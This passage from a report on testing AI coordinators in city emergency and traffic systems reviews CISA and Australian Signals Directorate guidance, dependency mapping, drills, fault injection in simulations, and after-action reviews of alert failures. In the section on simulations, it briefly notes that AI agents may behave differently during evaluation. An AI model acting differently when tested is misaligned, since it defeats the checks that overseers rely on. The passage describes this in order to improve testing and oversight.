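Fires usually leave minutes instead of seconds to act, but waiting for approval can use up those minutes. An after-action review of the January 2025 fires found that Los Angeles County's process for telling the public about evacuation decisions was slow and convoluted and involved several leaders, according to OPB's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025). Only four staff members had trained on the new alert software. Requiring one more official to approve every alert might have caught the missing boundary on 9 January, but it would have delayed all the correct warnings.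 An automatic check for a missing boundary takes a fraction of a second, so it is a much better way to catch that error.

### What governments advise

Two sets of official guidance cover many of these designs. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published in December. Operational technology means programmable systems that act on the physical world, and the agencies include systems that automate traffic. They advise operators to check first whether an established tool would do the job. If operators do use AI, they should:

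- keep a way back to ordinary automation or manual control, and set thresholds for when to use it
- limit active control by AI without a person involved
- list the AI components and everything that relies on them
- send data out to the AI without giving it a permanent connection into the control network.

They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" and warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand.

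The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published guidance on AI agents in May 2026 that is stricter about the choice of task. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work, starting with little access and widening it in phases. An uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Organisations should also be able to return to an earlier working version. Until standards mature, the agencies write, planners should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

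Taken literally, the May guidance rules out a language-model coordinator that dispatches ambulances, because that is not low-risk work. It would allow one that summarises calls or drafts messages for staff. The advice to stop when uncertain also needs care in a city, because a coordinator that stops during a flood leaves staff with more to do, and they need a way to continue without it.

Neither document reports a test of its recommendations, and CISA and its partners describe theirs as voluntary. Other evidence supports some of the advice. New York's traffic lights in 2019 and the simulated Polish power grid both did well because equipment could run without central control, and SafeOrchestrate supports checks outside the language model, although only for simulated tasks. The weakest recommendation seems to be the May guidance's suggestion that several agents approve actions with moderate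 stakes, with a person added only when the stakes are high. Agents built on similar models share many errors, so three approvals may be little more reliable than one.

### Listing what the parts share

A city can begin testing on paper by listing its devices in rows and the things they depend on in columns, such as power supplies, data links, clocks, firmware versions and AI models. The columns with the most entries show where a single fault would affect the most devices. In Port Alder, the column for the time server would have entries for the signals, detectors and cameras. In New York in 2019, a column for receiver firmware would have had an entry for every radio site on the network.

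The list has to follow each dependency to its end. Telstra's servers could take the time from many sources, but some of those sources had got it from one another, so counting them would have been falsely reassuring. Xing and Lin recommend tracing how each layer of an AI system depends on the layers below it, which they treat as an open research problem. Lists also go out of date, so the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise comparing the register of agents with the agents that are actually running.

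They also recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT. Analysts start from an accident they want to prevent and work backwards to the commands that could lead to it. A command can be dangerous if it is missing, given when it shouldn't be, given too early or too late, or stopped too soon or continued too long. Applied to evacuation warnings, this method would have raised the possibility of an alert to the wrong area, even if nobody had guessed that a boundary might vanish. But it depends on people imagining the accident, and it doesn't estimate how likely the accident is.

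### Switching parts off

A drill tests whether the defaults and backups on the list exist in practice. A city could disconnect the coordinator for an hour on a quiet morning while dispatchers work from maps and radios, and compare their response times with those on a normal day. Washington State's transport department, WSDOT, has a test method for the conflict monitors that come with its signal cabinets. The practice is worth copying for other safeguards, because a broken monitor causes no trouble until the controller fails as well.

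Drills can themselves cause failures, as when one led to Hawaii's false missile alert in January 2018. Staff can drill on a separate system that has no connection to the public, but that doesn't test the real connection. Even if a backup works in 12 monthly drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, by the same calculation as for SafeOrchestrate's ten runs. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 100 attempts would take 299 successful drills, or about 25 years of monthly ones.

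The greater gap is that switching a part off tests how the system handles missing data, but not wrong data. A drill that stopped Port Alder's time server would have gone well without showing what a wrong time would do.

### Adding faults to a simulation

Engineers can test the effects of wrong data more safely on a copy of the system. They can set one clock four minutes slow, repeat an old reading or remove the boundary from an alert, and then trace which services change. CISA and its partners recommend starting with simple simulations, moving to realistic equipment that doesn't serve the public, and only then testing on the live system. The May guidance adds "chaos testing", in which engineers deliberately break parts to see how the rest responds.

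Language models are harder to test because the same test can give different results. Xing and Lin point out that established software-testing methods assume a program does the same thing each time and has a fixed set of actions, while an agent may choose a new plan on every run. They propose tests that feed agents conflicting goals, noisy data and failed tools. Each test must be repeated many times, and testing must start again with each new version of the model. The May guidance adds that agents may behave differently during evaluation. It acknowledges that current methods are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly represent real conditions, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

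Combinations of failures are also difficult to test. A system with 50 parts has 1,225 possible pairs of failures and 19,600 groups of three. At ten minutes each, the groups of three would take 136 days of nonstop testing. They are worth testing, because three separate faults combined to cause the earthquake alert of December 2025, but a city would have to choose which ones to test. The list of shared parts is the best guide, because a fault in one shared part can cause several failures at once.

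A simulation also contains only the faults that someone put in. Genasys could not reproduce the missing boundary even after it had happened.

### Publishing what went wrong

Reviews of real failures reveal faults that nobody had imagined. They are most useful when they give exact times and show what people saw. Los Angeles County's *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026) includes maps of the alert zones at different times of the night and pictures of the phone messages about which zones to alert.

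A review can miss a failure that falls outside its scope. KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* reported that the county's main after-action review omitted the false alert of 9 January 2025 because the review covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires, and the alert concerned a third. The county also told the station that Congressman Robert Garcia's report had already addressed the alert. But Garcia's report had suggested that the county's reviewers investigate Genasys's account of the cause, so each review left that question to the other.

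Reviews also rarely cover near misses, such as a wrong target that a dispatcher corrected in time, although these are more common than disasters and do less harm. Cities may hold back details that would help an intruder, and Dallas never explained publicly how someone set off its sirens in 2017. A review can still identify the missing safeguard without explaining how an intruder got in.

Publishing findings about a fault helps others only if they check their own equipment for it. New York reviewed a GPS fault in 2019, but the same fault still affected Telstra in 2026.
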